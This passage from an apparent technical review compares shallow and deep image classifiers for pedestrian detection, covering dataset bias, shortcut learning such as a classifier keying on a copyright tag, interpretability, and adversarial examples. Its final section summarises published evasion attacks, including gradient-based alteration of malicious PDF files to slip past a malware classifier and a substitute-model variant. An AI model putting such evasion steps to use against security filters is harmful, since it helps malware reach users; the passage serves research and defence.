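For safety, the two detectors differ most in how good they appear when tested on their own dataset. Developers who saw a score of 30 would know the detector was poor before it left the laboratory, but those who saw a score of 90 would think it works. Both detectors had dataset bias, but it was harder to notice with deep features because the score on their own dataset was so high.

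Deep features can also reduce bias, as they did for cars. The deep detector was trained on toy cars and scored 90.9 on MSRCORID, a collection of real cars, where the SIFT detector scored about 25. Tommasi and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the object and the collection. They suggest that cows are harder than cars because their bodies bend and vary more.

A further test separated the effect of unfamiliar cows from that of unfamiliar backgrounds by again using cows from other collections but taking all the background images from the training collection. For detectors trained on ETH80, the drop with SIFT counts shrank from 92.6 to 33.3 percent, while the drop with deep features shrank only to 88.4 percent. The SIFT detector had apparently failed mostly on new backgrounds and the deep detector mostly on new cows. But the pattern was reversed for detectors trained on MSRCORID,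 and 18 cow images per test are too few to support a general rule from either result.

The experiment with 40 kinds of object depends less on a few images. Classifiers trained on the Caltech-256 collection recognised 25 percent of its objects with SIFT counts and 73 percent with deep features. On two other collections, they averaged about 12 percent with SIFT counts and 38 percent with deep features. Deep features were far better on all the collections. Their relative drop in accuracy was slightly smaller, but they fell by 35 percentage points, compared with 13 for SIFT counts.

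Remedies for dataset bias did not carry over so easily. *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) split a classifier's weights into a part shared by all datasets and a correction for each one. On a new dataset, developers would use only the shared part, which should describe the visual world in general. When Tommasi and colleagues tested this method, it usually helped with SIFT counts, but with deep features it usually did worse than pooling all the training images. They suspect that more accurate features bring out the differences between datasets and leave less common information for the method to use. Developers therefore have to test remedies from shallow learning again on deep networks.

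### Modern networks and larger collections

By 2024, researchers had spent more than a decade building larger and more varied collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test of naming the dataset an image came from, to see whether this work had reduced bias. They trained a modern network on a million images from each of three huge internet collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. It identified the source of new images correctly 84.7 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent for guessing. Twenty researchers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4 percent, despite having unlimited time to look through labelled examples.

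The network might have recognised technical traces, such as those left by a website's image compression. To check this, Liu and He trained and tested it on images they had blurred, recoloured, shrunk or added noise to. Accuracy fell but stayed between 75 and 81 percent for most of these changes, and was still 68.4 percent with images of 32 by 32 pixels.

Liu and He also ruled out simple memorisation. When they divided a single collection at random into three false datasets, a network could memorise which dataset each training image belonged to if there were few enough images, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. The real collections must therefore differ in ways that carry over from one image to another, although they say that the exact form of these differences remains largely unclear.

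The rise from 39 percent in 2011 to 84.7 percent in 2024 is hard to attribute to network depth, because the two tests differed. The earlier classifier had to choose among twelve collections and the later one among three, and the later one had a thousand times as many training images per collection. With only 10,000 images per collection and no data augmentation, the modern network scored 43.2 percent, not far above guessing. With a million, also without augmentation, it scored 76.8 percent, which means that much of its success came from the amount of data.

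The size of the network mattered less. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 percent, and the gradient-histogram detector has more than half as many. Liu and He suggest that deep networks may be inherently able to capture dataset bias. Their results fit that idea, but they did not train a support vector machine on hand-designed features from the same million images. Without that test, nobody knows how much of the remaining difference comes from depth.

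A network that can tell which dataset an image came from does not necessarily perform badly on other datasets. Liu and He therefore also trained a network on each of six datasets, using a task that needs no labels, and measured each network's loss on all six. On each dataset, the network trained on that dataset alone had the lowest loss, but training on a mixture of all six, with the total number of images unchanged, gave the lowest average loss. Pooling datasets had also helped the linear classifiers of Tommasi and colleagues.

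Later work has tried to find out what the networks pick up. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) transforms the images to isolate different types of information and looks for differences other than the objects they contain. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) groups images by meaning without using labels. It also reports that others have adapted the naming game to autonomous-vehicle datasets and used artificial images to reduce the bias they found.

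### Children in front of pedestrian detectors

Dataset bias can leave some road users worse protected than others. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared how often 33 detectors missed children and adults. The study added age labels to the test images of Dalal and Triggs's dataset and applied them to the detectors' published results. It found that 27 detectors missed children more often than adults, including all 24 with an overall miss rate below 30 percent.

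At least 27 of the 33 detectors were shallow, since they used boosting or support vector machines. Two were deep networks, and Brandão did not list the types of the other four. Brandão grouped the detectors separately by classifier, features and training data, so each detector belongs to several groups. The table shows the average gap for the most informative groups.

| Group | Detectors | Extra misses for children, in percentage points | Child miss rate divided by adult miss rate |
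|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 4 | 3 | 1.06 |
| AdaBoost, a form of boosting | 19 | 3 | 1.29 |
| Deep network | 2 | 11 | 1.86 |
| Training images from INRIA only | 21 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Training images from INRIA and Caltech | 6 | 10 | 1.71 |
| All detectors | 33 | 4 | 1.31 |

The two deep networks had the largest gap, but they are too few to support a conclusion. Six detectors trained on images from INRIA and Caltech, none of them a deep network, had nearly the same gap, and it was statistically significant. The gap was also statistically significant for 13 detectors whose features were sums over rectangles in transformed copies of the image. Brandão compared finished detectors and did not vary one factor at a time, so his results cannot separate the effects of classifier, features and training data.

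The ratios are also hard to interpret because the detectors differ in overall accuracy. A detector with the deep networks' average gap of 11 points and ratio of 1.86 would miss about 13 percent of adults and 24 percent of children. The same calculation for the linear support vector machines gives roughly 50 and 53 percent. These are rough reconstructions from averages, but they suggest that the more equal detectors had similar miss rates for adults and children mainly because they missed so many people of any age. Brandão similarly notes that the best detector in his comparison missed children at almost twice the rate of adults but found more children than the second-best detector did.

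The test contained only 589 people, of whom about 41 (7 percent) were children. One missed child therefore changes the miss rate for children by more than two percentage points, and the average gap of 4 points corresponds to fewer than two children. All the detectors were tested on the same children, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 33 separate experiments would be.

Brandão offers two explanations for the gap. Detectors may fit the appearance of adults too closely because the training images contain few children, who are a minority of the population and often in school when photographers are out. Children may also be harder to detect, since they are smaller and more often run, sit or bend down. More training images of children would address the first cause, but the second would affect any method to some extent.

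*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, tested eight deep-learning detectors on four datasets of street images taken from vehicles, with about 20,000 age labels. Four were general object detectors, such as YOLOX and Faster RCNN, and four were built specifically for pedestrians. On average, the miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap was only 1.19 points between women and men and 0.44 between skin tones, although at night the detectors missed women noticeably more often than men.

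The tests behind the 20-point gap for deep detectors and the 4-point gap for mostly shallow ones differed too much to show that depth made the bias five times worse. Brandão used photographs of people in towns, many of them close to the camera, while Li and colleagues used images from moving vehicles and included pedestrians only 50 pixels tall. Children lose more detail than adults at the same distance, so the driving images may have been especially hard for them. The later study tested no shallow detectors, so it is unknown whether one would have had a smaller gap or simply missed more adults and children alike.

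### Accuracy at home and elsewhere

The comparison missing for pedestrians has been made for simpler images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models and tested each on images like its training data and on images from a different source. They mainly used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, including cars and trucks. Besides deep networks, they trained support vector machines, random forests, boosted decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other older methods.

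Both the older methods and the deep networks lost accuracy on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and the same linear relationship held between their accuracy on the original and on the new version. That relationship explained more than 99 percent of the variation between models, so a model's accuracy on the original predicted its accuracy on the new version almost exactly. Training a network on fewer images, or for less time, lowered both accuracies but did not change the relationship between them.

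The line is straight only after a transformation. Miller and colleagues plot Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This stretches the scale near 100 percent, where a small gain in accuracy removes a large share of the remaining errors. Models on the same line can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving to new images lowers the transformed accuracy by 0.4. A model with 95 percent accuracy on the original images then falls to 89 percent and loses 6 points, while a model with 60 percent falls to 44 and loses 16.

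A simplified calculation shows how such a line can arise without any depth. Suppose that d numbers describe each image, and that they scatter around a mean of μ for pedestrians and −μ for background, with a spread of σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ and no offset is then right with probability

acc_old = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)).

In a new city, pedestrians may stand out less from the background, and images may vary more. The mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

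Φ⁻¹(acc_new) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_old) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖).

The first term depends on the classifier only through its old accuracy, so it puts every linear classifier on a line with slope α/γ. The second term is usually small, because in many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The gradient-histogram description has 3,780 features, so θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√3780, or 0.016. Miller and colleagues prove this only for linear classifiers, but nearest-neighbour and random-feature classifiers followed the same line in simulations.

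These results are evidence against the idea that deep networks are especially fragile when the data change. On the collections where the line holds, a network does about as well on new images as its home accuracy predicts, and an older method with the same home accuracy would do no better. The line applies only to some changes of data, so these results are compatible with the cow experiment, in which home accuracy rose sharply but performance elsewhere hardly improved. Miller and colleagues found no such line for images of tumour tissue from a new hospital. Models with 95 percent accuracy at the old hospitals scored from about 50 to 95 percent at the new one.

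The older methods in the study also differed from those used in cars. On CIFAR-10, most of them worked directly on pixel values, without gradient histograms or SIFT. A method designed to tolerate brightness changes might lie above the line for those changes. None of the tests used driving images, so the evidence about shallow road detectors is indirect.

### Bias in rules without training data

A hand-written lidar rule has no training set, but its limits depend on what its designers had seen or imagined. Liu and He recall that early researchers checked their algorithms on one or a few photographs. According to Torralba and Efros, the model-based methods that came before learning "focused mostly on staplers". A collection of a hundred household objects, created partly in reaction to this, included things with printed surfaces, such as medicine bottles, that a description of shape alone would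 not capture.

The lidar rule for pedestrians can become biased in the same way. Suppose an engineer tunes it on drives recorded on weekday mornings, when most children are at school. Everyone in the recordings is taller than 1.1 metres, so the engineer sets the minimum height to 1 metre. Because the engineer based that height on biased recordings, the rule misses toddlers for much the same reason that a learned detector would.

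Only a little bias can enter in this way, because the rule considers nothing except size and speed. It cannot come to depend on the colour of the pavement, as a detector working on camera images can. (One shallow classifier even recognised horses by a copyright tag in their photographs.)

However, new recordings do not correct the rule unless someone notices the problem and changes the limit. Hand-designed features have a similar disadvantage. The tall, narrow window of Dalal and Triggs suits upright people. Retraining the support vector machine on pictures of crouching children would change its weights, but the window and the histograms would stay the same. A deep network could also adapt its features if its developers collected enough of those pictures.

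## A shallow classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag

A classifier can score well on a biased dataset by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not part of the object. Psychologists know a similar effect from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading his questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates "Clever Hans" behaviour in machine learning with the use of shortcuts.

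Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a shallow classifier with a deep network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs showing twenty kinds of object. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 80.45 percent for the shallow classifier and 81.60 percent for the network. But the shallow classifier relied largely on a copyright tag in the corner of some photographs, while the network relied on the animal.

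### How a Fisher vector describes an image

The shallow classifier was a linear support vector machine trained on Fisher vectors. A Fisher vector records how the small patches of an image differ from typical patches. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied the same two models again and gave the settings in detail. The steps are these:

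1. Scale the image to at most 480 pixels a side and convert it to grey.
2. Describe overlapping patches of four sizes with SIFT, using 128 numbers for each patch. Compress these to 80.
3. Fit a mixture of 256 bell curves to the patches from all the training images. Each curve k represents one type of patch, with a mean μₖ, a spread σₖ and a weight πₖ for how common the type is.
4. For each patch l, compute γₖ(l), the degree to which it belongs to type k. Then record whether that degree is higher or lower than usual, how far the patch lies from the mean, and how its squared distance from the mean compares with the usual spread. The distance from the mean, for example, enters as γₖ(l) · (l − μₖ) / (σₖ√πₖ). This gives 256 × (1 + 80 + 80) = 41,216 numbers for each patch.
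5. Average these numbers over the patches in each of eight regions: the whole image, three strips and four quarters. Join the eight averages into one list of about 330,000 numbers.
6. Replace each number by the square root of its size, keeping the sign, and scale the list to length 1.

For each kind of object, a support vector machine then learns one weight for every number in the list, as in the gradient-histogram detector. Engineers designed everything else except the types of patch in step 3, which also come from the data.

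### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Bach and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to find out which parts of an image a score depended on. The method starts from the score and divides it among the inputs, one processing step at a time, until every pixel has a share.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the score is a sum over the D entries of the list, so entry d, with value x_d and weight w_d, receives

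R_d = w_d · x_d + b/D,

where b is the constant in the classifier's formula. The method then divides R_d among the patches in proportion to m_d(l), the amount that patch l contributed to the entry:

R_l = Σ_d R_d · m_d(l) / Σ_l′ m_d(l′).

Finally, it spreads each patch's share evenly over the pixels the patch covers. Suppose an entry has a relevance of 0.6 and three patches contributed 3, 2 and 1 to it. The patches receive 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first patch covers 100 pixels, each pixel gets 0.003 from it. Adding these shares over all entries and patches produces a heatmap of the image, in which positive values mark evidence for the object and negative values mark evidence against it.

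Contributions with opposite signs can nearly cancel, which would make the division unstable. Bach and colleagues therefore added a constant to the denominator, which means the pixel values no longer sum exactly to the score. For the deep network, they applied the same idea to each neuron, dividing its relevance among its inputs according to how much each input had contributed.

A heatmap can look plausible and still be wrong, so they also tested whether the marked regions affected the classifier's scores. They replaced image regions with random content, starting with the most relevant, and the Fisher vector scores fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order.

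### Horses, boats and sheep

The two models sometimes had similar scores for very different reasons.

| Object | Fisher vector, average precision | Deep network, average precision | Main evidence for the Fisher vector classifier | Main evidence for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | Copyright tag, hurdles, horse and rider | Horse and rider |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | Water below the boat | Outline of the boat |
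| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | Texture of the wool, grass | Outline of the sheep |
| Mean of all twenty | 59.99% | 72.12% | | |

Lapuschkin and colleagues report that about a fifth of the horse photographs carried the tag because they came from the same online collection. When they edited the tag out of one photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

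The tag cannot explain the whole score of 80 percent, since four fifths of the horse photographs lacked it. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps by similarity and found that the classifier also used horses with their riders and the wooden hurdles at riding competitions. The test score did not reveal the classifier's use of the tag, because the tag was about as common in the test images as in the training images. PASCAL VOC had been a standard benchmark for years before anyone noticed the problem.

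The Fisher vector classifier counted water as evidence for a boat, and parts of the boat that hid the water as evidence against one. It classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. A pedestrian detector that relied on the pavement in this way would be least reliable when someone stepped onto the road.

To measure this dependence on the surroundings, Bach and colleagues used the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects. Their outside-inside relevance ratio is

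μ = (average positive relevance per pixel outside the box) / (average positive relevance per pixel inside it).

If pixels outside the box average 0.002 and pixels inside average 0.004, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio above 1 means pixels outside the box matter more on average than pixels inside it. The measure is rough, because a box around a slanted aeroplane also contains a lot of sky.

The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the network, especially for boats and aeroplanes. It used little context for cars, bicycles and motorcycles. Bach and colleagues explain that all three appear in similar streets, so the street does not help to tell them apart. This low use of context is only partly reassuring for driving, where a detector also has to tell pedestrians from an empty street.

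### What the comparison leaves open about depth

Bach and colleagues compared two models that differed in much more than depth, so their experiment does not establish their conclusion that the Fisher vector classifier makes up for its lack of depth by using context.

The network had already learned its features from ImageNet, whose categories include "zebra" and "sorrel", a type of horse. Bach and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the training images of PASCAL VOC 2012, but trained the Fisher vector classifier only on the smaller 2007 set. The network's training had therefore included many horses without the tag. The network also received smaller images, in which fine detail such as wool or lettering is harder to see.

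The regions in step 5 also made the tag more useful to the Fisher vector classifier. Each quarter of the image has its own weights, so a tag that always appears at the bottom left affects the same few entries. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that these regions, together with the small and uniform training set, encouraged the shortcut. Engineers had introduced the regions because doing so improved benchmark scores.

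A fairer test would train the shallow classifier and the deep network from scratch on the same photographs. Without that test, the result shows that a shallow classifier can learn a shortcut, but not that a deep network would have avoided it under the same conditions.

### The network's own shortcut

The same network had also learned a shortcut. It required square images, so Bach and colleagues had padded each photograph to a square by repeating the pixels at its edge. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced a plain blue border. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the network had learned to use such borders as evidence for an aeroplane.

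They confirmed this by changing the padding. Random noise at the border lowered the aeroplane score considerably. In photographs without an aeroplane, sky-blue padding raised the score, and raised it more when placed above and below the picture than at the sides. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself, so this shortcut was weaker than the Fisher vector classifier's use of the copyright tag. It was also harder to find, because the researchers missed it when they inspected heatmaps for all twenty kinds of object by eye and noticed it only after software grouped the heatmaps.

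Other deep networks have relied on much more harmful shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that seemed to detect pneumonia on X-ray images but did much worse at new hospitals. It had learned to recognise individual hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was at each to make its predictions. The paper also reports that networks often fail to recognise cows on a beach, because most cows in the training images stood on grass.

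Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training images and on test images from the same source, but fails on images that differ systematically from them. In their toy example, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A simple three-layer network learns the positions instead of the shapes, and fails when the stars and moons change places. A convolutional network could not learn this shortcut because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. The design of a network can thus rule out one kind of shortcut, while the fixed regions of the Fisher vector made it easier to rely on the copyright tag.

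Geirhos and colleagues do not consider shortcut learning new in principle, and they treat the older research on dataset bias as work on the same problem. But they think deep learning has exposed much subtler shortcuts, including fine patterns that people can hardly see. A gradient histogram discards much of that fine detail, which limits the shortcuts available to a classifier that uses it.

They also write that standard deep networks rely strongly on texture and largely ignore an object's overall shape, and so classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Bach and colleagues had found the opposite for sheep, where the shallow classifier used the wool and the deep network used the outline. They suspected that the wool wasn't visible in the network's small input images. If so, the network's preference for shape came more from the image resolution than from its depth.

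### Experiments that vary only the depth

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) used artificial data to isolate the effect of depth. Each example had two hidden features. The core feature alone gave the right class 90 percent of the time, and the shortcut feature 85 percent. They encoded both features in a list of 100 numbers but made the shortcut 64 times as strong, so that a model could pick it up more easily.

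Some use of the shortcut is sensible in such data, since it carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each model with the best possible classifier:

bias = reliance of the model on the shortcut − reliance of the best classifier on the shortcut.

Reliance here means how much more closely the answers follow the shortcut than the core feature. The bias increased as the researchers added layers while keeping the data fixed. In related tests, linear models had little bias, but a single hidden layer with a non-linear function was enough to cause it. A mathematical analysis of simplified two-layer networks showed the same difference between linear and non-linear models.

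They also tested images that contained a circle and a square, whose colours indicated the class. ResNet-18, a common deep network, relied more on the shape that covered more pixels, even when its colour was the less reliable clue. This could matter on the road, where a distant pedestrian covers far fewer pixels than the background, although these images were much simpler than street scenes.

The horse example, in which a linear classifier relied on the copyright tag and a deep network did not, only appears to conflict with the results. The classifier was linear only in its last step, which followed a long series of non-linear ones. The tag also appeared specifically on horse photographs, making it so reliable that even the best possible classifier for that dataset would have used it. Hermann and colleagues measured only the reliance beyond that level. The horse example shows that biased data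 can lead a shallow model to use a shortcut, and the artificial data suggest that depth makes a model rely more on whatever is easiest to extract.

A hand-written rule can also rely on indirect clues, such as size and speed, but programmers have to choose each one, so a rule about copyright tags could not enter the software without anyone knowing. Unnoticed shortcuts of this kind therefore come from learning from data, and depth probably makes them more common or more subtle.

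### How well engineers understood their own features

The horse example is also relevant to Abrecht and colleagues' claim that deep networks are opaque partly because learned features replaced ones that engineers understood. They argue that this opacity weakens the case for a component's safety, because engineers cannot trace the sources of its errors and must instead rely on statistical tests of a black box.

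Bach and colleagues use the term "black box" for both of their models. Engineers could write down every formula in a Fisher vector, but nobody realised from the formulas that the classifier relied on the copyright tag. The hand-designed features also made the heatmaps coarser than the neural network's. A neuron has a separate connection to each of its inputs, but a histogram pools many pixels into one number, so the method had to spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels.

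Gradient histograms are simpler, but they also surprised the people who used them. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, wanted to know why a detector based on them had found a car in a patch of sea water. They developed a way to turn histograms back into images:

1. Collect millions of image patches and compute the histogram of each.
2. Learn two matching sets of building blocks, U for images and V for histograms, such that the same coefficients α rebuild both: image ≈ Uα and histogram ≈ Vα.
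3. For a new histogram, find a small number of coefficients that rebuild it from V.
4. Apply the same coefficients to U to get an image.

The image rebuilt from the sea water's features looked like a car. Images rebuilt from other confident false alarms also looked like what the detector had reported, including one of cherries that it had taken for a person. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that better training or more data would probably not remove such errors, because the features had already lost the information needed to tell the objects apart. A preprint of this work, *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012), had reported the same finding, so researchers were struggling to explain shallow detectors just as deep networks began to replace them.

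The rebuilt images are an imperfect record of what a histogram contains. The method often coloured grass and sky correctly, although the histograms do not explicitly store colour, so it fills in likely details from other images. Some of the car in the sea water may also have come from those images.

A test with people provides evidence that does not depend on the rebuilt images. A gradient histogram is usually drawn as a diagram with short strokes for the edge directions in each cell. Vondrick and colleagues showed these diagrams to MIT doctoral students in computer vision and asked which of twenty kinds of object each represented. The students were right 23 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. Online workers without that training were right 19 percent of the time with the diagrams and 38 percent with the rebuilt images.

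In another test, groups of 25 online workers judged whether rebuilt images showed a given object. Together they did about as well as the detector on cars, slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people. When they saw the original photographs of chairs, they were almost always right. The histograms, or the images rebuilt from them, therefore lacked much of the information that people need.

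Correcting local contrast was a deliberate design choice, but it had side effects that were hard to foresee. In a photograph of a man in a dark room, it amplified the faint edges behind him, and the rebuilt image showed a wall, a lamp post and a chair that people could not see in the original. At night, a detector of this type has to handle clutter that a person reviewing the images would not notice.

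### What it means to understand a model

Whether a support vector machine is easier to understand than a deep network depends on what an engineer wants to understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure well enough to know, for example, that it will reach a single best solution. These criteria apply to the four detectors roughly as follows.

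| Detector | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar rule with a few limits | Yes | Yes | Does not apply, since engineers set the limits |
| Support vector machine on gradient histograms | No, 3,780 products to add | Partly, since each weight belongs to a place and an edge direction | Yes |
| Support vector machine on Fisher vectors | No, about 330,000 products | Hardly | Only for the final classifier |
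| Deep network | No | Pixels have a clear meaning, most learned features do not | No |

Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. They are algorithmically transparent, but to perform as well as deep networks they often need heavily engineered features, which make their weights hard to interpret. He also argues that a long enough list of rules is impossible to take in. A lidar rule with hundreds of exceptions for wheelchairs, bicycles and hedges might be no easier to review than a small network.

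*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) defends the common view with a formal definition. It defines one class of models as more interpretable than another if it takes less computation to answer questions about why a model in that class classified a particular input as it did. Under standard assumptions, linear models and decision trees are strictly more interpretable than neural networks by this definition, and a further result suggests that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones.

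By this definition, opacity does increase with depth. But the proof concerns the classifier's inputs, which for a gradient-histogram detector are histogram values rather than pixels. A computer can quickly work out which values led the detector to classify the sea water as a car, but an engineer would still have to find out why water produces those values.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that relying on explanations added after a model is trained is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that developers should instead build models that people can understand from the start. Her examples include computer vision, so she is not simply recommending a return to older detectors. The padded borders support her concern, because experts had looked at the network's heatmaps without noticing the problem. The copyright tag is evidence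 against it, because a heatmap added afterwards revealed what years of ordinary testing had missed.

The difference is visible when an engineer investigates a missed pedestrian. With the lidar rule, the engineer can change the condition that failed and predict the effect. With the gradient-histogram detector, the engineer can list the contribution of every block of the window and might find that the edges of the legs were too weak, but the reason the weights have those values lies in thousands of training images. With a deep network, a heatmap shows only roughly which part of the image affected the output, so the engineer has to alter the image and rerun the network to test each suspicion, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the borders.

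## Deliberately altered images: support vector machines and optical flow

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Willers and colleagues count such manipulation as part of brittleness, which Abrecht and colleagues attribute to deep learning. The evidence from older methods is mixed. Small deliberate changes cause errors in linear support vector machines about as easily as in neural networks. However, a pattern that ruined the output of a deep network barely affected two classical methods for estimating motion.

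### Spam filters, PDF files and a handwritten 3

Spammers have long evaded learned filters by disguising words that the filters associate with spam or adding words that are common in legitimate mail. Researchers were analysing this evasion by 2004, but according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), the early work covered only linear classifiers and others with simple decision boundaries.

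A more general attack came from Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013. Suppose a classifier computes a score g(x) and reports malicious software whenever the score is positive. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker looks for the altered file x that makes g(x) as low as possible, with the condition that the distance between x and x⁰ stays below a limit. The search works as follows:

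1. Compute the gradient of g at the current x. It shows how strongly, and in which direction, each feature affects the score.
2. Change x by a small step against the gradient, which lowers the score.
3. If x is now too far from x⁰, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat until the score stops falling.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights w, whatever the input, so the attacker can change every file in the same direction.

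To illustrate the attack, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on 100 handwritten digits to distinguish 3s from 7s, using the 784 raw pixels of each image as input. They then altered a correctly classified 3 by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, about 2.5 percent of the change needed to turn a black image white. The classifier reliably classified the altered image as a 7, although it looked only slightly like one. *AdversariaLib* (2016), an open-source library for testing classifiers under attack, includes this case as a demonstration.

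The experiment with PDF files was more realistic. The classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. Removing content from a PDF can break it, so the attacker could only add keywords. Even so, 5 to 10 additions almost always got a malicious file past the linear support vector machine, at a setting where it wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of legitimate files. The attack mostly added the same keyword repeatedly, because its weight was the most useful to the attacker.

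The attacker did not need to know the weights. Biggio and colleagues also trained a substitute classifier on 100 files labelled by the classifier under attack. They optimised the changes against the substitute, and these changes worked on the original classifier almost as often as changes optimised against it directly.

A neural network with one hidden layer at first seemed much more robust than the support vector machines. Its score was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack's search stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the altered file towards known legitimate files, and the attack succeeded much more often. The network's apparent robustness was mostly due to a poor search, so any claim that a method withstands attacks depends on how hard the attackers tried.

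### Changes too small to notice

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = wrong label, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports tests on AlexNet, the deep network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. After changes that people could hardly notice, AlexNet classified all the altered photographs shown in the paper as ostriches. Similarly small changes stopped a car classifier built on another network from recognising cars.

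Szegedy and colleagues also tested linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, on images of handwritten digits. For each model they measured the average change per pixel, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), needed to make it misclassify every training image. The linear classifiers differed in how strongly training penalised large weights.

| Model | Hidden layers | Ordinary test error | Average change needed |
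|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty | 0 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 0 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, strong penalty | 0 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, 100 units per layer | 2 | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, 200 units per layer | 2 | 1.54% | 0.065 |

The most accurate linear classifier and the two networks were about equally easy to mislead. A stronger penalty made the linear classifiers harder to mislead but less accurate on ordinary images. The networks were small, with only two hidden layers, so the table provides little evidence about networks with dozens of layers. It does show that a classifier with no hidden layers can be easy to mislead.

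Random noise had a much weaker effect. Noise with a strength of 0.1, greater than that of the deliberate changes that misled the networks, barely raised any model's error above its level on unaltered training images. Misleading a model therefore requires carefully chosen changes, and tests with noisy images may not reveal this weakness.

Szegedy and colleagues emphasise that a relatively large share of adversarial examples also mislead other models, but in this experiment the share varied widely. Changes designed for the network with 100 units per layer misled that network every time, but they misled a larger version of it only 6.6 percent of the time. The larger version was just as vulnerable to changes designed for it. A model that resists changes designed for another model can therefore still be vulnerable to changes designed for itself.

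### How tiny changes add up

Linear classifiers are vulnerable to deliberately altered images because they add up contributions from many inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived this effect in a few lines in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

Take a detector that computes f(x) = w·x + b directly from n pixels, and suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. If ηᵢ is the change to pixel i, the new score is

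f(x + η) = w·x + b + Σ wᵢηᵢ.

To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then adds ε|wᵢ|, so the whole shift is

ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n,

where m is the average absolute weight. To hide a pedestrian instead of inventing one, the attacker reverses all the signs.

Let m be 0.01 and ε be 2/255, which is two grey levels in an ordinary digital image. With 100 pixels, the score shifts by about 0.008. With 10,000 pixels, it shifts by about 0.78, although each pixel still changes by at most two grey levels. Training a support vector machine aims for a score of at least 1 on windows that show a person, so a shift of 0.78 would take a window that scores 1 most of the way to 0, below which the detector misses the person.

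Random changes of the same size largely cancel out. If each pixel becomes brighter or darker by ε at random, and all the weights have the same magnitude, the typical shift is only ε · m · √n. For 10,000 pixels, that is about 0.008, one hundredth of the deliberate shift.

The calculation assumes that the average weight stays the same as the number of pixels grows, but it may shrink. A camera with twice the resolution in each direction records four times as many pixels of the same scene, and training might produce weights a quarter as large. The sum of the absolute weights would then stay the same, and so would the possible shift. A classifier's vulnerability depends on how large that sum is compared with its usual scores, so the number of pixels is only a rough guide to vulnerability.

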